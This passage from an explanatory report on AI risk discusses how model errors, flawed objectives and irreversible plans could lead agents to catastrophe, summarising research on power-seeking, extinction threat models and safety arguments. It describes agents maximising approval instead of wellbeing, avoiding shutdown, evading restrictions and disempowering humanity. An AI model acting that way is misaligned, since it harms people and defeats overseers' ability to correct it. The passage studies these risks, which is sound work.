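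| Accuracy per prediction, k | Accident from a wrong prediction | Harm from a flawed objective |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 1.6% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% |

The risk from mistaken predictions peaks when the model is about 83% accurate, then falls to zero as the model becomes perfect. If the objective is sound, improving the model beyond that peak makes the agent steadily safer. But if the objective may be flawed, the total risk keeps rising, from about 7% at 80% accuracy to 10% with a perfect model. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the chance of a loophole in the objective were 1% instead of 10%, a perfect model would be much safer than one with 80% accuracy.

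People also use models differently as they improve. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision and operators trust it with 100 times as many decisions, the number of mistakes rises tenfold. But designers can use better models to test plans and detect flaws in objectives, so greater capability doesn't necessarily increase the risk.

### Hazards that allow no second attempt

Engineers usually correct a model after it fails, so nobody has to foresee the error. Planning weakens this protection, because an agent can use its model to work out a long plan that has never been tried. If the plan is catastrophic the first time the agent carries it out, the correction comes too late.

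Repairing visible errors can also mislead engineers about the errors that remain. Suppose a model contains 999 errors with recoverable effects, each with a 10% chance of causing an incident in any month, and one error with irreversible effects and a monthly chance of 0.1%. Engineers repair each recoverable error as soon as it causes an incident. After two years, incidents have fallen from about 100 a month to about 8. If the irreversible error hasn't yet caused an incident, its chance of doing so in the next month is still 0.1%. The model has improved, but the fall in incidents is not evidence that the irreversible error is gone.

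Carrying out a plan in stages can reduce this danger. For example, an operator could loosen the setting at one substation and watch what happens before changing the rest. This works only if the harm appears on a small scale first, and a grid might not become unstable until every substation has changed.

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, expect people to give AI systems projects that would take humans years, such as finding a cure for cancer. They don't assume that these systems are superintelligent. They argue that such projects would offer many opportunities for irreversible, catastrophic actions and involve problems that nobody could fully anticipate. Keeping the total risk below 1% over 10,000 consequential decisions would require an average risk of no more than about one in a million per decision. Barnett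 and Gillen are mainly worried about systems that acquire unintended goals, but their points about scale and novelty also apply to a system with a wrong world model.

Feedback can correct objectives as well as models. Marklund and colleagues prove their results for fixed objectives, and suggest that continually updating the objective could ease the problem. Designers could respond to what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, caution that the feedback process can itself become a target for optimisation. An agent continually trained on people's approval may in effect maximise long-term approval, which can differ from doing what is good for them. Updating also comes too late for a plan that does irreversible harm on its first use, unless the agent asks about that plan beforehand.

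### Errors that shrink, average out or get repaired

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that flaws in AI systems will grow into catastrophic ones. He mainly criticises the argument that many kinds of agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The concern about model error doesn't depend on a claim nearly that strong, but several of his objections apply to it too.

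Thorstad argues that the range of mistaken goals narrows as systems become more capable and encounter more varied situations. In one experiment, a simple agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. He considers this much less likely in a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave the right moral reasons.

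This is a good reply to scenarios in which a system takes a crude instruction literally, although a chatbot's answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent would do. It is a weaker reply to scenarios in which a system mispredicts the consequences of its actions. A self-driving system can correctly rate collisions as bad and still overestimate how well the car will brake on ice. Wider experience should reduce such errors too, but less reliably for the unusual plans that a planner tends to select.

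Thorstad also points out that an imperfect goal need not be dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of human disempowerment, or value something else that it could pursue far enough to outweigh that harm. The earlier three-state example, in which a small misplaced reward outweighed a large one because the agent could collect it at every step, shows how the second error can arise. Even so, Thorstad is right that anyone predicting catastrophe has to explain why a small flaw would have such large effects.

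An agent that chooses the plan its world model rates highest tends to choose an overrated one, even when the model's errors average zero. Another objection overlooks this effect, known as the optimiser's curse. It accepts that world models and planners will always be approximate, but holds that their errors point in many directions, so an agent with a sound objective should still pursue the right goal, only less effectively.

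Model error alone is more likely to cause accidents than a long series of harmful actions despite clear evidence of harm. Once an agent with a sound objective observes that its plan is causing harm, it has reason to stop and to accept human correction. An agent with a flawed objective may instead have reason to continue. The main exceptions are hazards that the agent can't observe and hazards that are already irreversible by the time the agent observes them.

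Thorstad's last relevant objection is that a threat is serious only if it is *durable*, meaning hard to fix. He illustrates this with a mathematical argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them no further options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same argument implies that most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland. Either the threat has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case counting an agent's options reveals little about its behaviour.

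Many model errors are easy to fix once somebody knows about them. Engineers can add a missing stairwell to a map or collect braking data on ice. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure in an objective once they identify it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. When engineers correct the rating of one overrated plan, the planner switches to the plan it rates next highest, which may also be overrated.

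General remedies such as quantilisers don't require a list of failures, so whether the threat lasts depends partly on whether developers accept their costs.

### Can a simple model test the extreme claim?

Kovarik and colleagues consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They ask what a mathematical model would have to include to test a common argument for this hypothesis, but take no position on whether it is true.

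The problem has been compared to a debate in which Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Alice can't answer him with a model in which the Moon stands still, however rigorous her calculations are. Similarly, assessing each step of the argument for extinction requires a model with a particular feature.

| Step in the argument | What a model needs in order to test it |
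|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | What people care about must depend on more basic parts of the environment, so there can be no action simply labelled "harm" |
| An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment | The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction |
| A powerful agent would get round restrictions | At least one of: other agents that respond flexibly, an ability to make copies of itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or effects unknown to its designers |

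The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For example, the rules of chess are a poor model of medieval warfare, even though they describe the game itself accurately.

Each feature makes a model more complicated, but a rigorous proof requires a model simple enough for experts to find the best strategies and show that they are the best. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no model can include every feature and still be simple enough. The real world has every feature in the table, but it is too complicated for such a proof. Experiments might require building the systems whose safety is in doubt. The researchers conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect a danger of extinction from AI, even if it exists.

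By this standard, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* doesn't test the extreme claim. It assigns values directly to abstract outcomes, and its environment has no parts that an agent could dismantle. The grids, roads and corridors in this report are simpler still. They can show how a wrong prediction leads to a harmful choice, but not how likely such choices are to end in extinction. The lack of a convincing model isn't evidence of safety either, because people might be unable to build one even if the danger were real.

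Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might divide the question into smaller parts and study each with a manageable model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests several quantities to measure, including how often operators detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to respond, how often their response succeeds, and how often essential services recover from a disruption. Such measurements would show where safeguards are weak, but applying them to a global catastrophe would still require large assumptions. For example, how often hospitals recover from software failures is weak evidence about whether a country could recover from losing its entire power grid.
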